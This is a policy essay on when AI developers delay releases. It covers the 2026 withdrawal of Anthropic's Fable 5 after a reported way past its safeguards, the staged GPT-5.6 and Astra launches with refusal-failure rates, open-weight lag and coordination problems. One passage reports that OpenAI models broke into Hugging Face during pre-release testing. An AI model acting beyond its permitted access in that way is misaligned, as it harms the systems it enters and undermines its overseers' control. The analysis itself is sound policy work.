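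If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost nothing that the report described, because people who wanted to misuse it had plenty of substitutes. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but officials had less reason to dismiss its results after the government's own testers, from the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), those testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The government could still reasonably have wanted a few days to find out whether the bypass led to anything worse.

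The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for 19 days. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Alignment with US interests is too vague a condition for another developer to prepare for.

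The withdrawal also left defenders without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear technical grounds. That request seems fair, because a developer can't quickly fix a problem it hasn't been told about.

### GPT-5.6 waits thirteen days

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to start with a small group. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

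The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by The Stack. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to making it permanent, arguing in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Commerce Department staff tested the models, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

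The two sides disagreed about who had decided this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official replied that no permission was required or granted, and that the companies alone decided the timing. The official said the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order says only that its section on AI releases does not authorize licensing. The government keeps its other powers, including the export controls it had used on Anthropic. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

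There is little public evidence that the 13 days made anyone safer. Axios reported tests and meetings, but not that they led anyone to find or fix a flaw. Thirteen days is slightly less than the average time maintainers took to patch a serious flaw found with Mythos. The preview could have revealed a problem with GPT-5.6's safeguards, which was one of OpenAI's aims, but it was too short to give most software makers a useful head start.

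GPT-5.6 also suggests that Anthropic's restriction kept this level of skill scarce for about three months. That was the gap between Mythos Preview's restricted launch and the public release of Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months. The forecast was about many companies, and Sol is one rival compared on one test, with safeguards of its own, but it arrived well ahead of that forecast.

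### Astra and the "critical" threshold

OpenAI imposed the next delay on itself. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its testing of safeguards.

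A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Officials had briefed some companies on the new review framework that week, but they still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

OpenAI had a written threshold before it built Astra, which makes this the clearest condition-based delay of 2026. The company could use the threshold to decide when to slow down, but when to go ahead was less clear, because the policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

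On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company said the launch was "a certain number of weeks" late, partly because it had paused work after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring its models during training and testing added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run them, and that moving research into more secure systems caused further delays.

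OpenAI gave Astra first to organizations in its program for defenders, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Semafor compared this to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, but OpenAI planned to give defenders a head start of only days over paying users. An organization can find many flaws in a few days, but it will struggle to patch them and get users to install the patches in that time.

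OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced security features for longer. At first, only a small group of testers could use them, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI planned to admit more defenders once it was confident that Astra could help them without helping attackers too much. OpenAI set no date for this.

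Everyone else got a model with heavy safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists automated monitoring whenever Astra uses tools and stricter refusals for users OpenAI considers high risk. The company warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The delay seems to have produced a better-protected model. In one set of OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts would erode that advantage. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps trying, but the calculation shows why it needs the monitoring as well as the refusals.

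### What ended each delay

| Case | Trigger | Length | Who had early access | End condition | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news, impersonation and abuse | 9 months | Four research groups | OpenAI's judgment after each step | Research on detection; little visible misuse |
| Mythos Preview | Skill at finding software flaws | 9 weeks until Fable 5; full skills still restricted in November | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | Safeguards against misuse | Partners fixed many flaws; open-source projects fixed few |
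| Fable 5 withdrawal | Report of a way past its safeguards | 19 days | Nobody | Government lifted its controls | A new filter, against something weaker models could do |
| GPT-5.6 | White House request | 13 days | About 20 partners | Government testing and meetings | Little made public |
| GPT-6 Astra | Possible "critical" cyber capability | About 4 weeks from the announcement; longer for advanced security features | Selected defenders | Safeguards that satisfied OpenAI | More refusals of harmful requests in OpenAI's tests |

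In 2026, the developers waited until they, or the government, were satisfied with the safeguards on the model, rather than until the software was safe. Microsoft's researchers had waited for patches to DNA-screening software, but that was one weakness in a small industry. Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws in 680 open-source projects. If it had promised to wait until maintainers patched them all, the public might never have got the model.

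Waiting for safeguards is more practical because the developer can do the work itself, but it then judges its own work. The Commerce Department's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 partly checked the developers' judgement, but the government did not say in advance what a model had to do to pass.

### The rise in attacks that autumn

Attacks by people using AI became much more common a few months after these launches. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of these breaches to AI.

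The British agency described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. That doesn't sound like people using Astra to discover unknown flaws, although some of the resold access may have been to recent commercial models. An adoption lag of two or three months would fit Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which reached the public by July. Astra followed in September.

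The rise doesn't show that the head start failed, either. Project Glasswing was meant to remove flaws nobody knew about, and the British agency thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. Installing existing updates would probably have helped most victims more than early access to Mythos. There might also have been more attacks, or worse ones, if Anthropic had released an unfiltered Mythos to everyone in April.

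Someone could test this by comparing how often attackers broke into Glasswing partners and into similar organizations outside the program, before and after April 2026. The comparison would probably understate the benefit, since outsiders also install the patches that partners write. Investigators could also count how many of the autumn attacks used a flaw that Anthropic had already reported but nobody had fixed. A high count would mean that defenders knew about the flaws in time but could not fix them, and needed more people writing and installing patches.

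## Does a delay work if rivals release anyway?

While OpenAI was withholding Sora from the public in 2024, other companies released tools that could do much of what Sora could. By the end of July, anyone with an email address could make short, realistic videos. From mid-August, paying users of X could make pictures of the presidential candidates that ChatGPT would have refused to make.

| Tool | Released in 2024 | Who could use it | Limits at the time |
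|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVoice V2 (voice) | April | Anyone; open weights | Copied the sound of a voice better than its accent |
| Kling (video) | 6 June in China, 24 July elsewhere | Anyone with an email address, from July | Clips of a few seconds; refused topics sensitive for the Chinese government |
| Dream Machine (video) | 12 June | Anyone, with a free allowance | Five-second clips |
| Runway Gen-3 Alpha (video) | 1 July | Paying users | Clips of up to about 10 seconds; content filters |
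| FLUX.1 (images) | 1 August | Anyone; open weights for two versions | Developer kept the strongest version's weights |
| Grok's image generator, built on FLUX.1 | 13 August | Paying users of X | Few at launch, even for pictures of candidates |
| F5-TTS (voice) | October | Anyone; open weights | English and Chinese only |
| Mochi 1 (video) | 22 October | Anyone; open weights | Low resolution; needed expensive hardware |

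OpenAI's decision not to release Voice Engine widely can't have hindered a determined forger much, because other companies already sold voice cloning. ElevenLabs had offered it since January 2023, and by 2024 the company was blocking the voices of some American and British politicians. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six voice-cloning services and got a convincing fake of a politician in 193 of 240 attempts.

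The case for delaying Sora is slightly better, because its clips were longer and probably more convincing than its rivals'. But by early October, when OpenAI might otherwise have launched it, someone who wanted a fake clip of ballot stuffing could already choose from three commercial services. In the invented voice-cloning example, waiting stopped being worthwhile once 60 percent of the misuse could happen anyway with substitutes. The share for video that autumn was probably higher.

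OpenAI could still prevent casual misuse. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in August 2024, and many of them would never have signed up for Kling to play a prank. The later surge of sexualized images made with Grok showed how much people will misuse a tool inside an app they already use. Restraint by a company with a huge audience therefore prevents more misuse than the same restraint by a small one, though it works mainly against opportunists.

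### How far behind are open-weight models?

A delay protects very little once an open-weight model matches the delayed product. A company that hosts a rival model can tighten its filters before a vote or close an account, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a set of general tests to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

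Other estimates of the overall gap are longer. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate.

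Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model on Epoch AI's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. That July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The ranges overlap and the two groups use different tests, so the estimates don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

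### The longest useful delay

Suppose a company finishes a model that nobody else can match, and an open-weight equivalent arrives G weeks later. People who would have misused the company's model can then misuse the open one instead. Delaying the release beyond G weeks therefore prevents almost no additional misuse, except by people who can't or won't run an open model.

Raschka's figure of 64 days, just over nine weeks, is a better guide here than his 93 because it runs to the day people could download the substitute. If the company finishes its model as an eight-week election window opens, it can wait until the window closes and still release before the open equivalent. If it instead finishes 24 weeks before the window closes and waits the whole time, the open model arrives with about 15 weeks left, early enough for misusers to learn to use it before the window opens. The company then gives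 up 24 weeks of benefits to protect only the first nine, all of which fall before the election window.

The nine weeks also start when the first developer releases a model at that level. If a rival released one six weeks ago, a company that has just caught up has about three weeks of useful delay left, and perhaps none if the rival's filters are poor.

The lag varies, so a company shouldn't assume it will always be nine weeks. At launch, the open models that Raschka lists were mostly two to six months behind. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, no open model matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 that December. These figures are all for language models, and the lag for a voice or video tool may be very different. Tencent published the weights of a strong video generator, HunyuanVideo, on 3 December 2024, six days before OpenAI launched Sora.

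Defenders had a head start of about five months on software flaws. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar skill at building complete attacks, with safeguards that were easy to bypass. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's ranking of GLM-5.3 supports their finding about its skill. Mozilla had plenty of time to respond, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software needed far longer than five months.

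An open model with these skills also makes slow patching more dangerous. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Once such a model is out, defenders gain more from shipping fixes quickly than from any further delay by the developer of a closed model.

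### Leaving the dangerous skill out

Instead of delaying Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

This kind of restraint suits open weights because it has no end date and applies to everyone who downloads the model. It also doesn't need a filter, which users of an open model can remove. But the model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, so most of the new skill evidently came from somewhere else, most likely general programming ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks, though neither completed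 the hardest one. Someone with enough computing power and the right data could probably also train the missing skill back in.

Moonshot also offered the model as a hosted service from 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Twelve days is enough time to notice a glaring problem and cancel the weight release, but too short for defenders to do much.

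### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if all developers want to do what is best for the world, they are likely to release too many dangerous systems. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. The person who acts is therefore the one with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value, which is usually too high.

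Their model makes this precise. Let V be the true value of a release, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Each of N developers estimates V with an independent random error, and F is the cumulative distribution function of those errors. One developer correctly sees that a harmful release is harmful with probability F(−V). All of them see it with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that somebody releases is:

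1 − F(−V)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation of them, a single developer makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes it rises to about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten, even though each developer is just as careful.

Something like this happened with GPT-2. One researcher withheld his copy, but people could still get a similar model because students elsewhere published theirs.

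AI companies profit from releasing, which pushes all their estimates upward and makes the problem worse than in the model. But they also read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are correlated, and ten companies may behave more like three or four.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Each can also require a bigger margin of safety by asking how good the release would be if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of their model, where releases are as likely to be good as bad, each of four developers should release only if its own estimate of the release's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Or developers can defer to the group, for example by following a law or a majority vote, even if they still disagree privately.

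The second remedy needs no communication, so it is the easiest for competitors to adopt. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse is a problem only for naive decision-makers, who don't allow for it.

### When deferring to the group is wrong

If four rivals have finished similar models and kept them back as too dangerous, a company considering a release has strong evidence that releasing its own would be dangerous. The rivals' inaction is no evidence of this if they simply haven't built such a model yet. Outsiders often can't tell which is true, and the company may not know either.

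Deference also goes wrong when the group is already too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and too little happens. The confidential review of the DNA-screening report had a similar problem, and a release that needs approval from several agencies could too.

The people able to release something may also not be the only ones whose views should count. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If the public had been included in a vote, the majority might have supported the leak. Similarly, if AI companies voted among themselves on whether to release a product that affects an election, the electorate would have no say.

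*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession in the original paper by Bostrom and colleagues, that history does not clearly favor conformity. Many advances came from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some recklessness helped. Neither reply settles the historical question. But it gives little reason to release a hosted AI product against the judgment of peers, because a company that waits eight weeks loses only that time. The case for deferring to peers is strongest for open weights, which the developer cannot recall after release.

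### What forecasters told OpenAI before GPT-4

A delay might also change the rival's release date, which has been treated as fixed so far. Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the launch would affect the race between AI developers. OpenAI worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and speed up AI development.

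The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this "acceleration risk", as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports both predictions but gives no figures for the size of either effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it launched GPT-4 without the further delay. OpenAI also cautioned that quiet publicity is less effective when a product offers something new that anyone can use, presumably because users spread the word themselves.

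The forecasts are reasonable but untested, and a delay would probably have had a limited effect. Anthropic offered its chatbot Claude to customers on the day GPT-4 came out, and Google opened its own, Bard, a week later. Both companies had begun that work well before, partly in response to ChatGPT. Six more months without GPT-4 might have reduced the pressure on them and would have given other companies less to imitate, but ChatGPT had already been released.

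An eight-week election delay would have a much smaller effect on the race. A rival might even hurry to take advantage of the gap.

### What the joint commitments require

One company's delay achieves little on its own, so the obvious answer is for companies to delay together. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

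The letter doesn't commit its signers to anything. They signed as individuals, and they asked for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signers had doubts even about that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

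Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signers turned to Washington because everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI paused some of its work on safety grounds, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports Helen Toner's view that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. That fits a condition-based delay well, but two companies can each sincerely claim to have taken enough time and still release weeks apart.

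Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they agreed to no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signer could release a model the day before an election without breaking these commitments. The United States and China, where the strongest models come from, did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, although some of their employees had signed the July letter.

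Competition law is one reason to leave dates out. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a joint promise to release nothing until December as an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive might not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. European law is somewhat more flexible. It exempts agreements that benefit consumers if the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains, but the companies have to prove this.

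No court seems to have ruled on a joint delay of AI models. Companies face less legal risk if each one announces its own policy, if they share information about attacks and help write testing standards, or if they follow a law that requires them all to wait. Privately exchanging launch dates is much riskier, even when the purpose is to avoid releases near an election.

### Does waiting help another country's developers?

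In June 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected after the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. He wrote that the United States had planned to win the AI race by favoring innovation, and "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* adds that American companies could be slowed by limits that Chinese rivals don't face. US funding pauses for pathogen research raise the same worry.

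Axios also cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If so, delaying an American model would have protected nobody. But tests published the next month found that American models still led. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, and Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot's model scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

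Measured against Epoch AI's average gap of four months, the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 used up about a tenth of that lead, and an eight-week election delay would use up nearly half. These delays reduce only the lead in models that customers can buy. The developer's staff can keep using the finished model, including to build the next one, so delaying a release sets a country back much less than halting research would.

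Releasing early can help foreign rivals too. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model's main international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. Developers elsewhere can also study a released model and train their own on its answers, which they can't do before its release.

The objection that rivals will release anyway is much stronger against a long delay with no clear end. Customers who need a tool now may build their business on a Chinese model and stay with it. Usage of Chinese open models was already rising that June, although Axios attributed this to their low cost. Investors and executives told Axios that they could accept rules but not case-by-case decisions. If a company and its customers know when a delay will end, the company can plan around it and the customers are less likely to leave.

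## How should a developer decide on a delay and set its end?

Scientists affected by the biology moratoria rarely knew when the pauses would end, because they were waiting for governments to write rules. A developer drawing on that experience has to work out which parts apply to an AI tool that is ready shortly before an election.

### How far the comparison with biology goes

Flu experiments take laboratory skill, which slows down anyone who wants to copy them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modeled on steps in building a virus. Help from mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their success. In another study, which used biology tasks that needed only a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers think people overstate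 the laboratory barrier, and newer models may lower it. For now, withholding a biological method can probably hold back an unskilled person for much longer than withholding an AI tool can, because a rival may match the tool within months.

A company can withdraw a hosted model, so releasing one too early does less lasting damage than publishing a dangerous paper, and delaying its release is less valuable. A company cannot withdraw open weights once it has released them, and leaving a dangerous skill out of them may not help for long. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data for the model, which generates DNA sequences. Other researchers then trained it on data from 110 such viruses and restored some of the missing ability.

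The biology pauses mostly hurt researchers and patients, while the officials who were late with the rules lost little. The projects that NIH stopped in 2025 even included antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. A company that delays its own release loses sales while it waits, so it has a reason to finish the work but also to declare it finished too early.

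US officials could stop flu research by withholding money, but they can't stop an OpenAI release that way. In June 2026 they asked the company to limit GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Biologists had by then been arguing for half a century about who should decide on such restrictions.

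Some AI models are dangerous before release, just as an altered flu virus is dangerous before anyone publishes research on it. A voice-cloning tool that never leaves the company's servers does not threaten an election, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in pre-release testing. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, called such incidents AI's version of "lab leaks" and wanted the president's order on AI cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally. He is right that a rule covering only releases would miss this danger.

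The biology pauses also differ from election delays because scientists were waiting for reviews and rules, while developers wait for a dangerous period to pass. Biosecurity rules may even loosen in an emergency. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 lets agency heads ask for a faster review of research needed in a declared public health emergency. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes restricting some data about viruses but lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when researchers need the data most.

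Biology therefore doesn't directly support waiting until after a vote, but it does suggest that a developer should ask who will need the tool during the sensitive period. For example, journalists need access to a new generator before the election if they want to learn to recognize its fakes. Biology's other lessons concern condition-based delays, especially how long they last.

### Planned and actual lengths

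| Delay | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 experiments, 2012–2013 | 60 days | About a year |
| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | About a year | 3 years and 2 months |
| New US policy on gain-of-function research, 2025–2026 | 120 days | 441 days; the funding suspension continued after that |
| GPT-2, 2019 | No end date | 9 months |
| Sora, 2024 | "A few months" from mid-March | Almost 9 months |
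| Voice Engine, from March 2024 | No end date | No general release after 2 years and 8 months |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5, 2026 | No end date | 9 weeks |
| Fable 5 withdrawal, 2026 | No end date | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | "A couple of weeks" | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | No end date | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's newest model, from 30 November 2026 | 6 weeks, or longer if the company is not satisfied | Not over in early December |

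The three biology delays lasted three to six times as long as planned, and the scientists could do little to speed them up. Most of the AI delays were shorter, partly because the developers did the necessary work themselves and were losing money during the delay. But the developers usually gave no planned length, so nobody can tell whether those delays finished late. GPT-5.6's delay is the only AI delay in the table that finished on schedule.

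An overrun can turn a worthwhile delay into a harmful one. In the invented voice-cloning example with no substitutes, waiting through the eight-week election window brought a net gain of 24 units. Each further week loses 2 units of benefit and prevents only 1 unit of harm, so the net gain falls to zero after another 24 weeks. The delay has then lasted four times as long as planned, and the H5N1 pause overran by a larger factor than that. A company considering a delay that ends when a condition is met should check whether it would still be worthwhile at three or four times the planned length. If not, the company needs a final date as well as a condition.

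### From the record to a procedure

A company should begin by writing down the misuse it fears, including who would do it and whom it would hurt. The description should be specific enough to test, such as "A prankster clones a mayor's voice and tells voters that the polls have closed," rather than a broad term like "election risk." Microsoft's researchers knew exactly which failure they wanted DNA companies to fix, and the companies fixed much of it. NIH's 2025 definition was so broad that it included tuberculosis research its own scientists had judged safe.

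Identifying who might misuse a release also helps a developer decide whether to delay it. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish finished products, which people with almost no technical ability can misuse, from data and code that help only people with some skill. Holding back a finished app mainly stops unskilled people, not a foreign intelligence service.

The company then needs evidence that this misuse peaks around the vote. False messages about polling hours do, because they are useless in any other week, but voice fraud against grandparents does not. Few companies will have measured how much the misuse increases, but they can check abuse reports from earlier elections or ask election officials what they saw. If nothing suggests a peak, the company should stop basing the delay on the election date and consider only whether to wait for a safeguard.

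The developer also has to estimate the adoption lag and the share of misuse that substitutes would allow. The lag is hard to guess for a new product, and for Grok it was only a few days. Substitutes are much easier to check, because staff can attempt the feared misuse with rival tools, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with voice cloning. US officials apparently skipped this check before they forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

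Before delaying the whole tool, the company should look for a narrower restriction. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* does this for biology by sorting data into five levels and leaving the lowest, which contains the vast majority of biological data, unrestricted. A narrower restriction for voice cloning was in use by 2019, when a company called Lyrebird required users to speak particular phrases so that they could not simply upload a recording of someone else.

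A narrow restriction can leave gaps. One is what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of research become dangerous when combined. The Brennan Center's researchers found a simple version when they combined two image tools. Testers should therefore test the restricted product together with other tools.

Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways to end a delay. In a timed release, the developer sets a date in advance. With periodic evaluation, it reconsiders at fixed intervals, such as every two months. In an "evented" release, it waits for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technology. A company can combine these by setting a date, reviewing the decision once before then, and ending the delay early if a rival releases an equally capable tool with no safeguards. The last condition keeps the company from giving up the benefits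 of release for nothing. But if every company adopts it, the least careful one sets everyone's release date, so it should apply only when the rival's tool makes the misuse the delay is meant to prevent just as easy.

If the delay ends on a condition, someone has to be able to meet that condition. The botulinum hold was flawed because nobody could. Someone should also be responsible for the work needed to meet it. In the H5N1 plan, nobody was responsible for the secure sharing system.

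The company should publish its reason and the end date, unless doing so would teach people how to carry out the misuse. For example, it can say that it is adding a consent check before an election without explaining how testers got around the old one. The US order of May 2025 set a similar standard for biology by requiring a public source of information on federally funded research programs that would note which projects had stopped, according to PRIA (2025), a service that tracks regulations. A published date also lets outsiders hold the company to it, which they could not do with Voice Engine because OpenAI never set a deadline.

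Finally, the company should find out whether the delay helped. People have skipped this step more often than any other, which is partly why the effect of the 2014 pause is still a matter of opinion. Before the delay begins, a company could write down how much misuse it expects and what share of it will move to other tools. After the vote, it could ask fact-checkers which tools people had used to make the fakes they found. If nearly all of them came from rival tools that could make equally convincing fakes, a delay next time would probably achieve little. Fact-checkers miss some fakes and can't always identify the tool, so the answer would be rough, but better than what companies have now.

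### A voice-cloning tool ten weeks before a vote

Suppose a company finishes a hosted voice-cloning tool ten weeks before a national election. It fears that local pranksters and minor political operatives will use it to fake calls from candidates and election officials. It defines the sensitive period as running from six weeks before the vote to two weeks after, to cover the count.

This example uses the same invented weekly figures as before: 5 units of harm in the sensitive period, 1 unit of harm in other weeks, and 2 units of benefit in every week. People need two weeks to start misusing the tool at scale. If the company waits until the sensitive period is over, it delays the tool by 12 weeks and loses 24 units of benefit, but it prevents 40 units of harm in the sensitive period and 4 in ordinary weeks.

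The alternative is to release the tool on time with a consent check for those 12 weeks, so that it clones a voice only after the speaker reads a randomly chosen sentence aloud. Suppose the check stops 80 percent of the misuse and 10 percent of the legitimate use. The table shows the net gain compared with releasing the tool immediately without restrictions.

| Choice | No substitutes | Substitutes allow 75% of the misuse |
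|---|---|---|
| Wait 12 weeks | +20 | −13 |
| Release with a check that stops 80% of misuse | +31.2 | +6 |
| Release with a check that stops 30% of misuse | +10.2 | +0.8 |

If staff find that rival services already clone voices well in the country's main language, the right-hand column applies, and the company should release the tool on time with the check. Waiting would be the worst choice in the table because most of the fake calls would happen anyway, and legitimate users would go without the tool for 12 weeks.

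Several facts could reverse this decision. If rival tools handle the country's language so badly that nobody would believe their output, the left-hand column applies, and the company should wait unless its check stops at least about 53 percent of the misuse. It should also wait if it has not had time to test the check and has good reason to fear the check is weak. With no check, waiting is worthwhile only if substitutes would allow less than about 45 percent of the misuse.

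With a longer adoption lag, the election would not affect the decision. If people needed 12 weeks or more to start misusing the tool, a release ten weeks before the vote would add no full-scale misuse to the sensitive period. The election would also be irrelevant if the feared misuse turned out to be ordinary bank fraud that is equally common all year. The consent check may still be a good idea in these cases, but it wouldn't need to be tied to the vote.

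If the company had planned to publish the weights, which would make the check useless, it could instead offer the tool as a hosted service for the first 12 weeks and publish the weights afterwards. That preserves most of the benefits and gives staff time to learn how people misuse the tool before the company loses control of it. If testing shows that the misuse would be severe in ordinary weeks too, the company should not publish the weights when the 12 weeks end.

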